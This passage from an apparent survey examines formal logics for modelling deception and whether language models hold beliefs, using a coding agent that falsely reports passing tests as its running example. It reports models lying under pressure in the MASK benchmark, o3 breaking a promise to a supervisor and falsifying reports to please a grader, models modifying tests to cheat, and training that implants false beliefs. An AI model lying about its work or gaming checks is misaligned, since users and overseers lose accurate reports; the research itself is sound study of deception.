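When the user finds out that the coding agent lied, she might complain that if it had reported honestly, she would have known that the tests failed. This is a counterfactual about her knowledge, whereas the added observation links in causal games describe a related counterfactual about what she would have done if she had known. A formula for her complaint needs a knowledge operator inside an intervention, and Barbero and colleagues built a logic that allows this.

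### Intervening on everything an agent considers possible

An *epistemic causal model* is a structural causal model together with a non-empty set T of situations that an agent considers possible. A situation gives every variable a value, and every situation in T has to obey the equations. The actual situation, w, is always in T. The main clauses are

$$(T,w)\models K\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad (T,v)\models\varphi \text{ for every } v \text{ in } T$$

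$$(T,w)\models [X=x]\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad (T_{X=x},\,w_{X=x})\models\varphi$$

$$(T,w)\models [\psi!]\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad (T,w)\models\psi \text{ implies } (T^{\psi},w)\models\varphi$$

Here $w_{X=x}$ is w after the intervention that sets X to x, and $T_{X=x}$ is the result of making the same intervention in every situation in T. The formula $[\psi!]\varphi$ means that φ holds after the agent observes ψ. Observing ψ removes from T the situations in which ψ is false, leaving $T^{\psi}$.

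In Barbero and colleagues' example, Billie stands in front of a button that controls a sprinkler. The sprinkler works only if the button is pushed and the circuit is closed. She can see the button and the sprinkler but not the circuit, which is in fact closed. Nobody has pushed the button, so she considers two situations possible, one with the circuit closed and one with it open.

| Situation | Circuit | Button | Sprinkler | Sprinkler if we set Button to 1 |
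|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $w_2$ (actual) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Billie had pushed the button, the sprinkler would have worked, so [Button = 1] Sprinkler = 1 is true in $w_2$. She doesn't know this, because the same formula is false in $w_1$. If she had pushed the button *and seen the sprinkler work*, she would have known that the circuit was closed:

$$[\text{Button}=1]\,[\text{Sprinkler}=1\,!]\,K(\text{Circuit}=1)$$

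To check this, we set Button to 1 in both situations. The sprinkler then works in the second but not in the first, so seeing it work rules out the first. The circuit is closed in the only situation left.

The observation step is essential. Without it, both situations would remain and she would still not know about the circuit. More generally, the logic has the axiom

$$[X=x]K\varphi \leftrightarrow K[X=x]\varphi$$

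so an agent knows after an intervention exactly what it already knew the intervention would bring about.

The user's complaint has the same form as the statement about Billie. Suppose she has read the agent's report that the tests passed but doesn't know whether the agent is honest. As before, an honest agent reports what it saw and a dishonest one always reports a pass. Three situations are consistent with that report.

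| Situation | Tests | Honest | Report | Report if we set Honest to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $u_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $u_3$ (actual) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If we set Honest to 1, the report in the actual situation changes to a failure. Reading it rules out both situations in which the tests pass, so she knows that they failed. Her complaint is therefore correct, and we can prove it in the logic.

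However, the same calculation goes wrong if the actual situation is $u_2$, in which the agent is dishonest but the tests happen to pass. Setting Honest to 1 doesn't change the agent's report that the tests passed, but it makes the agent honest in every situation the user considers. According to the logic, she would therefore have known that the tests passed if the agent had been honest. But she would have read the same message with the same doubts about the agent, so she surely would not have known.

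### Hidden acts, false beliefs and mistaken causal laws

The error arises because the user automatically learns of the intervention. Setting X to x makes X = x true in every situation in $T_{X=x}$, so the formula

$$[X=x]K(X=x)$$

holds in every model. If the agent deletes the log, the user knows that the log is gone. If it becomes dishonest, she knows that too.

This makes it impossible to exploit anyone's trust. Suppose a user is sure that the agent is honest and is waiting for it to report whether the tests passed. If we set Honest to 0, the agent reports a pass whatever the tests show. But the user now knows that the agent is dishonest, so she learns nothing from its report and remains unsure about the tests. Barbero and colleagues point out that their definition assumes the agent whose knowledge is being considered knows about the intervention. They consider this reasonable when that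 agent is doing the counterfactual reasoning, but less plausible when someone else is reasoning about what that agent would know.

A modeller can include a secret that already exists, as in the table, where Honest differs between situations and so the user is unsure whether the agent is honest. But the logic can't describe an agent doing something without the user finding out, either in fact or in a counterfactual.

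The logic also cannot describe a false belief. Its only operator for what an agent thinks is K, and T always includes the actual situation, but a deceived user has ruled that situation out.

Treating the lie as an observation doesn't help. If the tests fail, the condition in the third clause is never met, so every formula that begins with [Tests = 1 !] is true. This makes it true both that the user would know the tests passed after this observation and that she would not. She can observe that the agent *reported* a pass, because it did, but this can only leave her unsure about the tests.

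The logic also rules out mistakes about what causes what. Suppose the coding agent gives the user a clean-up script and says that it deletes only temporary files, when it actually wipes her database. Let Run be 1 if she runs the script and Loss be 1 if she loses her data, with the equation Loss = Run. Every situation in T has to obey this equation, so [Run = 1] Loss = 1 is true in all of them. By the clause for K,

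$$K[\text{Run}=1]\,\text{Loss}=1$$

She therefore knows that the script will destroy her data, whatever the agent tells her. John, whom the medical bot deceived about a drug, would also know that the drug was addictive. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that their models cannot represent even uncertainty about causal laws.

### Adding a variable that selects the law

A modeller can fairly easily restore uncertainty about laws by turning the disputed law into an ordinary fact. She adds a variable, Wipes, which is 1 if the script wipes the database, and changes the equation so that Loss is 1 only if Run and Wipes are both 1. The user can now consider two situations possible, one with each value of Wipes. Running the script would destroy the user's data in only one of them, so the user no longer knows what it would do.

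The sprinkler example already works this way. Whether the circuit is closed determines whether the button has any effect, so Billie, who is unsure about the circuit, is also unsure what the button does. If she pushes it and watches, she finds out which law applies.

This repair requires the modeller to list the candidate laws in advance. It allows the user to be unsure which law applies but not to be wrong about it, because she still considers the actual situation possible.

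It also fails when the candidate laws differ in the direction of causation. Suppose the server crashed and the tests failed, and the user doesn't know which caused the other. With a variable that selects between the two laws, the equation for each event has to include the other event. That creates a causal cycle, which the logic doesn't allow, even though only one direction applies in any given situation.

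In *Observing Interventions*, Barbero, Schulz and colleagues (2021) suggest the more thorough solution of letting the causal model itself vary between situations. Each situation could then have its own equations, so the crash could cause the failures in one and result from them in another. They say this change is not hard to make but raises the difficult question of how an agent should learn causal relationships.

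### Learning from an experiment

Their 2021 paper mainly addresses a different limit. In the earlier logic, an agent learned nothing from an intervention unless the formula included a separate observation. The 2021 logic adds a set of *observables*, variables whose values the agent always knows. After an intervention, the agent keeps only the situations in which the observables have their actual values.

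They illustrate this with Sarah, who has a new flashlight. She doesn't know whether its battery is charged, and in fact it is empty. If she pressed the button, the light would come on only if the battery were charged. She would see it stay off and conclude that the battery is empty. The formula [Pressed = 1] K(Battery = 0) is therefore true, even though she couldn't have predicted this beforehand.

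If the agent's report is observable, the user's complaint becomes simply

$$[\text{Honest}=1]\,K(\text{Tests}=0)$$

This is true in the first version of the example, where the tests fail. But in the version where they pass, the logic still implies that she would have known this if the agent had been honest, because she still learns of every intervention. According to the paper, this assumption could be dropped once there are several agents, but it leaves that to future work. In the new logic, whatever someone knows is still true, and everyone still knows the causal laws.

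Barbero and colleagues draw on the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge to justify observables. On this account, someone knows a proposition only if they came to believe it by a method that wouldn't have led them to believe it if it were false. Looking at a flashlight is such a method for finding out whether it is on. But an agent that always reports that the tests passed would say so even if they had failed, so a user who relies on its reports doesn't know that the tests passed, even when they did.

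### Changing a fact or changing what others see

A deceiver can also interfere with what others observe. In *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, by Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, agents have three kinds of action. *Investigating* a variable reveals its value, *intervening* changes the value, and *misinforming* leaves the value alone but makes other agents see a false one if they investigate later. For example, fixing the buggy code is an intervention on the test results, while replacing the failing log with a fake passing one is misinformation about them.

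The main example is Mafia, a party game in which each player has a secret role. Claiming to be the Detective doesn't change anyone's role, but it may well change how the others vote. An agent is easy to fool if it has only noticed that confident players often tell the truth. An agent with a causal model can work out that the claim doesn't make the player a Detective, and that players in several roles have reasons to make it. A member of the Mafia might want to escape suspicion, while an innocent player might want to draw attention away from the real Detective.

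An ordinary causal model can represent misinformation as an intervention on a separate variable for what the log shows. But in Barbero and colleagues' logic, the user would know that someone had set this variable by hand, so the log would show a pass in every situation she considered and she would learn nothing from reading it. Fritzen and colleagues avoid this by keeping a separate record of each agent's evidence. When one agent misinforms the others about a variable, the fabricated value goes into their records but not into its own.

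The framework allows a hidden act but doesn't fully account for false belief. Its records contain what an agent has seen or will see, and it has no belief operator, so it can't express the difference between a user who trusts a fake log and one who suspects it is fake. The paper's purpose is to help an agent choose its next move by searching through possible sequences of actions. The search tree grows exponentially with the length of the game, and the paper presents no experiments.

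### Knowing what caused something

A deceived user may also want to know what caused her mistake. One line of work has studied knowledge of causes using the *situation calculus*, a logic in which all change results from actions. A "situation" in this logic is a starting state followed by a sequence of actions, not an assignment of values to variables. The main cause of an effect is the action that made it true, as long as no later action undid it. Earlier actions also count as causes if they made the main cause possible or enabled it to have that effect.

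*Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (Khan and Soutchanski, 2019) uses the example of a driverless car whose collision-avoidance system a hacker can corrupt. If the system is corrupted, turning damages the car. The car drives to a junction and turns, a hacker attacks the system, and the car drives to a second junction and turns again. If the system was sound at the start, the second turn caused the damage, and the attack and both drives were earlier causes. If the system was already corrupted, the first turn caused the damage and the attack was irrelevant. An agent that doesn't know the system's initial state can know every action in the sequence and that the car is damaged without knowing what caused the damage.

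This definition of cause doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise, so it gives the right answer for the user with the stuck status page. The lie made her believe that the tests passed, even though the page would have done so too. The definition gives the wrong answer for the user who already believed this and was about to rerun the tests, because the lie didn't start her belief. Khan and Soutchanski describe a second type of cause, a *maintenance cause*, which prevents something from undoing an effect. The lie to this user seems to be one, but their paper covers only causes that bring about an effect.

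*Knowing Why* (Khan and Lespérance, 2021) makes "this action caused that effect" a formula of the logic, so it can appear inside a knowledge operator. Knowledge can also be a cause or an effect. In one example, a thief goes to a bank, waits in the queue, peeks at a customer's PIN, leaves the queue, steals her card, drinks a coffee and withdraws $500. Going to the bank and peeking cause the thief to know the PIN. Because nobody can withdraw money without knowing the PIN, these two actions are also causes of having the money, along with stealing the card and making the withdrawal. Waiting in the queue, leaving it and drinking the coffee are not causes of either result.

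This example also shows how little the logic can express about secrecy. Everyone learns of every action, so the customer knows that the thief peeked at her PIN, though she doesn't learn what the thief saw. The 2019 paper has the same rule, which fits badly with its example of a secret ballot, where people know the outcome but not who cast the deciding vote.

Both logics also require knowledge to be true. If we said that the user could ship the code only when she *knew* the tests had passed, no lie could get her to ship a bug. Khan and Soutchanski suggest using belief instead, so that an agent could be wrong about which actions had taken place. They leave this to future work because beliefs, unlike knowledge, sometimes need revising.

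*Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) allows an action to have several possible outcomes. The agent knows what it did but doesn't see how the environment responded. For example, a robot visits three places in turn, knowing that either the first or the second is risky. Going to a risky place may make the robot vulnerable to attack, but it won't notice if this happens. When it later checks itself and finds that it is vulnerable, it knows that its first move was a cause, because that move either made it vulnerable or put it within reach of the place where it became vulnerable. Once it also checks the second place and finds that it is risky, it knows that its second move made it vulnerable.

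We could come closer to a hidden act by treating the user's request for a report as her action and the coding agent's honesty as an unseen response from the environment. She would then be unsure whether the agent had lied, but she could not be deceived, because she would still consider every possible response, including the actual one. The agent would also become part of the environment, with no beliefs or intentions of its own. Letting outcomes depend on chance doesn't allow the user to be mistaken about causal laws either. If the clean-up script wipes the database only some of the time, she still knows that it might.

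### Giving each agent its own beliefs

A model of deception must give each agent its own set of possible situations, which may leave out the actual one. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) uses models of this kind. They contain no causal equations, but they show how one agent can change its mind without the others noticing.

Suppose agent a comes to believe p and agent b is unaware of it. Thielscher and Son keep the old model and add a copy without a's links to situations where p is false. They then add a new actual situation with the same facts as before. From there, a's links lead into the copy and b's lead into the old model. Agent a now believes p, while b believes whatever it did before, including that a has no opinion about p. Thielscher and Son prove that this operation never changes the other agents' beliefs about the facts.

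The same idea can model a secret intervention. When the coding agent does something the user doesn't notice, we change the actual situation but leave her links pointing to the situations she considered possible before. The agent's links must lead to the changed situation, because it knows what it did.

The user in the earlier example is sure that the agent is honest. Before the message arrives, she considers only two situations possible. Either the tests pass and the agent reports a pass, or they fail and it reports a failure. In the actual situation, the tests fail but the dishonest agent reports a pass, so she wrongly believes that they passed.

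Suppose the agent had been honest. We set Honest to 1 in the actual situation only, so the agent reports a failure. She then rules out the situation in which it reports a pass and correctly believes that the tests failed. The model represents her false belief, the dishonesty she didn't notice, and what she would have believed if the agent had been honest.

A secret intervention also gives the right answer for the user who doubted the agent and whose tests passed. If the agent had been honest, it would have sent her the same message. She wouldn't have known it was honest, so she would still have considered the same three situations possible and wouldn't have known whether the tests passed.

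If each situation also has its own equations, people can be wrong about causes. The user with the clean-up script may consider only situations in which the script deletes just temporary files. She then believes running it would be safe, although in the actual situation it would destroy her data.

These calculations need more information than the original logic did. The counterfactual changes what the user reads, so the calculations have to start from what she believed before reading it. Sakama's belief atoms are dated, so they can distinguish her beliefs before reading from her beliefs after. The modeller also has to specify who notices each intervention. Logicians already do this for ordinary actions with *event models*, which list the different things that each agent may think is happening.

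Finally, the user may read something she had ruled out. Suppose a colleague has convinced her that the tests passed, so she considers only situations in which they pass and the agent says so. If the agent had honestly reported a failure, she would have had no situations left and would have believed everything, like van Ditmarsch's credulous hearer. Thielscher and Son point out the same problem in their own construction and study rules for revising beliefs that would avoid it. They adapt the standard requirements on revision to several agents and prove that one simple method satisfies all the requirements for a single revision and all but one for repeated revisions.

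However, the new information in their account is always about the environment, such as whether the tests passed. The account doesn't cover a user who learns that the agent lied to her and has to reconsider everything else it has said. Her original complaint also depends on how she revises her beliefs. The lie kept her from the truth if she would have trusted an honest report over her colleague, but not if she would have dismissed the report as a glitch and gone on believing that the tests had passed.

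## Do AI systems have the beliefs and intentions the definitions assume?

So far, the modeller has chosen the coding agent's beliefs. To say that it lied, we wrote $B_a\neg p$. Whether such a formula is true of a real AI system depends on how the system works, and the accounts make different assumptions about this.

| Account | What it assumes about agents |
|---|---|
| Logics of announcements | Consistent beliefs, belief in all logical consequences, introspection |
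| Causal rules | Only the beliefs and inferences that the modeller writes down |
| Logics of agency | The same as logics of announcements, plus a deceiver who knows how the target will respond and, for influence, a target who chooses rationally |
| Causal games | Stable goals and optimal play |

Causal rules assume the least, since they let an agent hold contradictory beliefs and miss obvious inferences. But they don't help determine which beliefs a system has. The other accounts can give wrong results for systems that don't fit their assumptions.

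### What goes wrong without each assumption

Suppose the user asks the coding agent whether all the tests passed, and it says yes. She then asks whether any failed, and it says yes again. If both answers express beliefs, the agent believes both that all the tests passed (p) and that they did not (¬p). By van Ditmarsch's definitions, its report of a pass is then both truthful and a lie. Carson's definition rules out deception here, because a deceiver must not believe p. The traditional definition does not rule it out, because the agent also believes that p is false. Inconsistent hearers are a problem too, because a sceptical hearer with contradictory beliefs would already believe the opposite of every message and so would ignore them all.

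Logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, causes a different error. Suppose the coding agent has written a function and read the tests for it. Without running them, it sincerely tells the user that they pass. But one fails, and this follows from the code, the tests and the rules of the programming language, all of which the agent knows. In the model, the agent therefore believes that the tests don't all pass, so its honest mistake counts as a lie.

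Introspection means that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it, so a liar in van Ditmarsch's logic always knows that it is lying. If the user asks the coding agent whether its report was honest and it says yes, that answer must be a second lie in this logic. But a system could use the failing log to decide which files to edit and still be unable to describe its own state accurately, in which case its answer would be a mistake.

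In the logic of agency, a deceiver knows its choice will give the target a false belief, which requires some model of the target's mind. Suppose the coding agent ends every job with "All tests passed" because users rated such messages highly during its training, and nothing in it represents what the user thinks. By that definition it hasn't deceived her, although she ships the bug. Causal games might still count this as deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* treats a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If developers retrained the coding agent with users who approved of every message, it might well drop the sentence. Whether it deceived the user then depends on whether retraining counts as adapting.

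The behavioural test of intention assumes that an agent's goals are stable. Suppose the coding agent reports a pass only because it has learned that users like cheerful messages, and doesn't care whether the code ships. An observer tells it that the code will ship today whatever it reports. This makes the job sound serious, so the agent starts to put accuracy first and admits the failures. By the test, the agent had been trying to get the code shipped, but in fact its goals changed. GPT-4's goals may also have changed when the user mentioned C-4.

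The causal-game definitions also assume optimal play. In the test-report game, the optimal policy is to lie whenever the tests fail. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, and one might lie in 30 runs out of 100 with the same failing log. Mixing the two reports is optimal only if both give the agent the same expected utility. If they do, honest reporting is as good for the agent as its own policy, and by the definition it doesn't intend to influence anyone. So either the definition doesn't apply to this agent, or its 30 lies count as unintentional.

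### Agents with a readable list of beliefs

Programmers can build agents that meet several of these assumptions. *Modelling Deception using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a deceiver called Donald and an interrogator called Ivan, both written in the programming language Jason. Each Jason agent stores its beliefs as a list of statements, each labelled with its source. The list can include statements about what another agent believes and which inferences that agent would draw.

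Let Donald be the coding agent and Ivan the user. Donald believes that the tests failed and that the code isn't safe to ship, but wants Ivan to think it is safe. Donald's list also includes the belief that Ivan would think the code is safe if he believed the tests had passed. When Ivan asks about the tests, Donald uses its record of Ivan's beliefs to work out what he would conclude from each possible answer. Ivan would conclude that the code is safe if told that the tests passed, but not if told that they failed.

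Donald then estimates its chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust in it, its own skill at reading that trust, and its confidence in its record of Ivan's beliefs. In the worked example these are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives about 0.26. A reckless Donald lies if the result is at least 0.25, while a cautious one requires 0.75. Donald is cautious here, so it tells the truth. But Ivan is sceptical and believes the opposite of what he hears unless his trust is at least 0.75, so he concludes that the tests passed and the code is safe. Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception", though in Carson's terms Donald misled Ivan without deceiving him.

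For an agent like Donald, $B_a\neg p$ means that a particular statement is in the agent's belief list or follows from that list by the agent's rules. An auditor can look this up, and can also see that Donald consulted its beliefs about Ivan before answering. Donald can introspect because its designers gave it a rule for it. Logical omniscience isn't a problem, because Donald applies only the inference rules in its program. Jason also represents believing that p is false differently from having no belief about p, so an auditor can tell a lie from a bluff.

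A language model has no list of sentences it believes. It converts text into long strings of numbers, transforms them in many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next word. When a coding agent built on a language model reads a log that records a failure, the log becomes part of its input, along with everything else it has read in that session, whether true or false. Nothing marks any of these sentences as ones the agent believes.

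### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that researchers should look for belief inside the model. Economists can learn what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but it is unclear whether a language model would care about money. They also say that behaviour is limited evidence because these models only produce text and don't plan far ahead, though this reason is weaker for a coding agent that edits files and runs programs over a long task. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person.

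They reject the argument that language models can't have beliefs because all they do is predict the next word. That confuses what training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans still keep track of what is true because doing so is useful. A model might likewise keep track of truth because this helps it to predict text. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for answering it:

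- **Accuracy**: the representation should mostly be right about things the model ought to know.
- **Coherence**: it should respect logic and not change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity**: it should work in the same way for different subjects.
- **Use**: the model should rely on it in deciding what to write.

In the test-report example, a representation of "the tests failed" should agree with the log. It should also match the representation of "not all the tests passed" and take the same form as the model's representations of other facts, such as where Paris is. Testing whether the model uses the representation requires an experiment. If researchers altered it so that it marked "the tests failed" as false, the agent should stop trying to fix the bug.

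Each standard is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. For example, researchers trained a detector to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity, and it was over 80 per cent accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The detector had probably picked up some other property that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Models also seem to represent truth differently in positive and negative sentences about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may turn out to have nothing that meets the standards, in which case saying that they have beliefs wouldn't be very useful.

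These standards are close to what the belief operator needs, but weaker, because they replace perfect consistency and logical omniscience with coherence, which comes in degrees. This seems sensible, since people don't meet the strict versions either. But $B_a\neg p$ is either true or false, so a modeller who relies on the standards still has to decide how much coherence is enough.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

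The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized another view, that a system has a belief if treating it as having that belief reliably predicts what it does. The causal-game definition treats acceptance (acting as though one knew something) as belief. This is a narrow version of the same view, because it considers only a single decision.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *Believe It or Not* why the number of situations examined matters. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, believe 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. One method was to state the claim persuasively in the prompt. Another, *synthetic document finetuning*, was to train the model on thousands of invented articles, textbooks and reports from a world where the claim is true.

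Whether models got the false claims from a prompt or from training documents, they used them in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from the claims, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. When Slocum and colleagues challenged the models, those that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up. Their internal activity also differed from their activity for facts they had learned normally. Models trained on documents usually defended the claim, even after a warning that their training had included something false.

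The prompted models acted on the claim without believing it in any deeper sense, like the user who ships a build to meet a deadline while doubting that it is sound. Acting on a proposition in one task is therefore weak evidence of belief. The experiment doesn't show that a coding agent merely accepts what it reads in a test log, however, because the prompts often contradicted what the models had learned before.

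Training on documents had limits too. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it, the model correctly said that the law was false.

### The case for using less mental language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that claims about deceptive AI go further than the evidence supports. It compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

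Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in the AI research. In one widely cited experiment, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This shows that the models can underperform on purpose, but a model that simply follows instructions would be expected to do the same. In other studies, researchers treated false statements as deceptive without ruling out mistakes. Summerfield and colleagues count a system as deceptive only if it misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. This is stricter than Carson's definition because it excludes a coding agent that bluffs about tests it never ran, which has no accurate representation to keep.

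Their most basic objection is that a language model can play many characters. Playing a gangster doesn't mean an actor wants to hurt anyone, and it doesn't predict what he will do off stage. If a model lies when a prompt casts it as an employee under pressure, it may only be playing the part.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a reason to think that playing a part can still involve something like beliefs. Andreas argues that a language model infers the beliefs and goals of whoever is likely to have written the text so far, and that its representations of them shape what it writes next, much as a speaker's intentions would. A coding agent's belief that the tests failed might then belong to the character it is playing in that session. That could be enough for the formal definitions, which require an agent to have beliefs and goals in one situation but not a lasting personality.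 The actor comparison is a strong argument against predicting from one role how a model will behave in another, but a weaker one against saying that the agent lied to this user, who really did ship the code.

Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions, counts instead of anecdotes, and hypotheses that the results could refute, but they don't claim that scheming is impossible. Two experiments from the same period or later meet these demands to different degrees.

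### Comparing answers with and without pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models under pressure to lie contradict what they say without that pressure. Each of about 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. In each example, one prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal, and others ask about the proposition neutrally.

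The researchers asked the neutral question three times and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief. If not, they recorded "no belief" and did not count any of the model's statements under pressure as lies. They used another language model to identify which value of the proposition each answer asserted. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

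Among the ten models whose rates the paper lists, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Larger models also gave consistent neutral answers more often, which may explain part of the fall in honesty, since a model with no consistent belief can't be scored as lying.

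These results support the claim that the models have beliefs in a modest sense. The models gave stable answers to neutral questions and then said something else, which is hard to explain as ignorance. But five answers test only a little of the coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein ask for, and answers alone don't show that a model would act on the proposition.

The benchmark provides less evidence about the case most like the coding agent's. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes how some of the prompts privately give the model specific facts and encourage it to tell the user something false. The researchers ask no neutral questions in this case because the facts are already in the prompt. The test shows that the model contradicted those facts, but it relies on the assumption that the model believed them.

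MASK fits badly with acceptance. If a model under pressure would say the same thing whatever the truth, its lie counts as a bluff, like that of the agent that always reports a pass. MASK also doesn't test intention. Ren and colleagues say they built an intent to mislead into the examples and didn't check for it. A model that writes a false press statement may be trying to convince the public or may just be doing what the prompt asked.

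In a follow-up designed to remove the pressure, they also asked GPT-4o whether what it had just said was true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest. This is good evidence that the labels identify statements the model will later say are false. It is weaker evidence of introspection, because a model could give the right answer by checking its earlier statement against the facts. It also doesn't settle the dispute about role play, since an actor would admit off stage that his lines weren't true.

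### Changing a belief and watching what the model does

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed and observed what they did. They wanted to know whether training teaches a model to seek a high score from its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its work, when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model seeking a high score can't be distinguished from one trying to follow the developers' wishes.

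They used synthetic documents, as Slocum and colleagues had, to train two copies of the same model. One copy's documents stated that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Neither set described how an AI system behaved, so the model couldn't simply imitate an example.

Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. The researchers ran the experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

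| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For the late version, the odds of breaking the promise were nearly 70 times as high under one belief as under the other, compared with about twice as high for the early version. A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

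Højmark and colleagues first tested their method by changing models' beliefs about one party at a time, using models they had trained to please a known party. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was given documents saying that European law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must agree with the law and adopted the style. To avoid this problem, the researchers used documents that gave two parties opposite preferences. The method then usually identified which party each model had been trained to please. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader's preferences in three of four sets of tasks.

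They also compared ordinary models with models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by modifying the tests. The comparison used neutral style choices, such as two ways of building a list in Python. Switching the grader's preference moved the choices of the openly available model gpt-oss-120b towards that preference by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points in the ordinary version to 15 in the version that had learned to cheat.

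This is better evidence of belief than an answer to a question, because the documents changed what the models did in tasks the documents hadn't shown them performing. It at least partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. It also fits the formal definition of acceptance well, because the late version mostly acted as though it knew what the grader wanted, and acted differently when it had the opposite belief. But the definition compares single actions, while 87 and 9 per cent are rates, so the late version accepted the claim only to a degree.

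This belief is about what the grader rewards, not about whether the model's own statements are true. Suppose someone ran the experiment on the coding agent, and only the copy that thought the grader wanted good news reported a pass. Both copies might know that the tests had failed. The result would explain why their reports differed, but finding out what they believed about the tests would require separate evidence.

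The evidence about intention is substantial but incomplete. If the model breaks its promise when this earns approval and keeps it when honesty does, approval seems to be part of its reason for acting. The behavioural test of Ward and colleagues is slightly different because it requires guaranteeing the outcome whatever the model does. A third set of documents could do this by describing a grader that gives full marks either way and a leadership that still wants honesty. If the late version then kept its promise, its promise-breaking in the first case would count as done for the sake of approval.

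Even this wouldn't show that the model intended to deceive the supervisor. The task required it to make the promise, so its false assurance may have been a required step rather than a means it chose. In one transcript, the model wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and went ahead. Højmark and colleagues say they chose such transcripts as illustrations. They also warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match its final action, which is why they measured behaviour.

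### When answers change with the prompt

Inconsistency across prompts affects belief, acceptance and intention differently. It is the most direct problem for belief defined by possible situations, because one set of situations has to account for everything the agent believes. No such set fits the model that uses the inverse cube law in one conversation and rejects it in the next. Giving the model a separate set for each type of conversation would make its beliefs consistent within each type, but "the agent believes that the tests failed" would then be true or false only relative to a type of conversation.

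MASK's rule of ascribing no belief is stricter. Under it, a coding agent that says at random whether the tests passed would never count as lying about them, so these claims would not lower its honesty score. This is odd, because telling the user that the tests had passed would be a bluff, which could still deceive her.

Acceptance allows more inconsistency, because it concerns one decision at a time. The coding agent may act as though the tests failed when it chooses which files to repair, then report a pass an hour later. This is how a liar behaves, not a defect in the agent's beliefs, and the repair work is the best evidence that it knew the tests had failed. A problem arises when trivial changes of wording alter the same decision. If the agent reports a failure when the user writes "Did the tests pass?" and a pass when she writes "Have the tests passed?", there is no single answer to what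 it would have done if it had known the truth.

Intention is the hardest to establish in practice, since one can infer it only by comparing what the agent does in two situations. Suppose telling the agent that the code will ship anyway lowers its rate of false reports by 20 points. If rewording the request can change the rate just as much, the drop isn't evidence of intention. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both copies of the model the same tasks and sampling each about 300 times in the promise experiment, so that differences in wording couldn't explain the gap. But training on the documents may have changed more than the beliefs they described. In the early version of o3, training on either set of documents made the model break its promise much less often, perhaps because so much of the text was about honesty.

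## Can the definitions be used to detect deception?

A program can check for deception if it has a complete description of the situation. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* presents such a program, which applies the causal-game definition to agents in small games. An auditor who has only a coding agent's messages and logs lacks most of that description.

### The definition as a program

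The program takes a game, both agents' policies, a reference policy, a proposition φ, and the names of the suspected deceiver and the target. It then goes through the settings of the game one by one. In each setting, it

1. gives the chance variables their values and lets both agents follow their policies
2. works out whether the deceiver intends to cause the target's decision, judged against the reference policy
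3. works out whether each agent believes φ
4. looks up whether φ is true
5. returns "deceptive" if the deceiver intends the decision, the target believes φ, the deceiver doesn't, and φ is false

If no setting meets all four conditions, the program returns "not deceptive".
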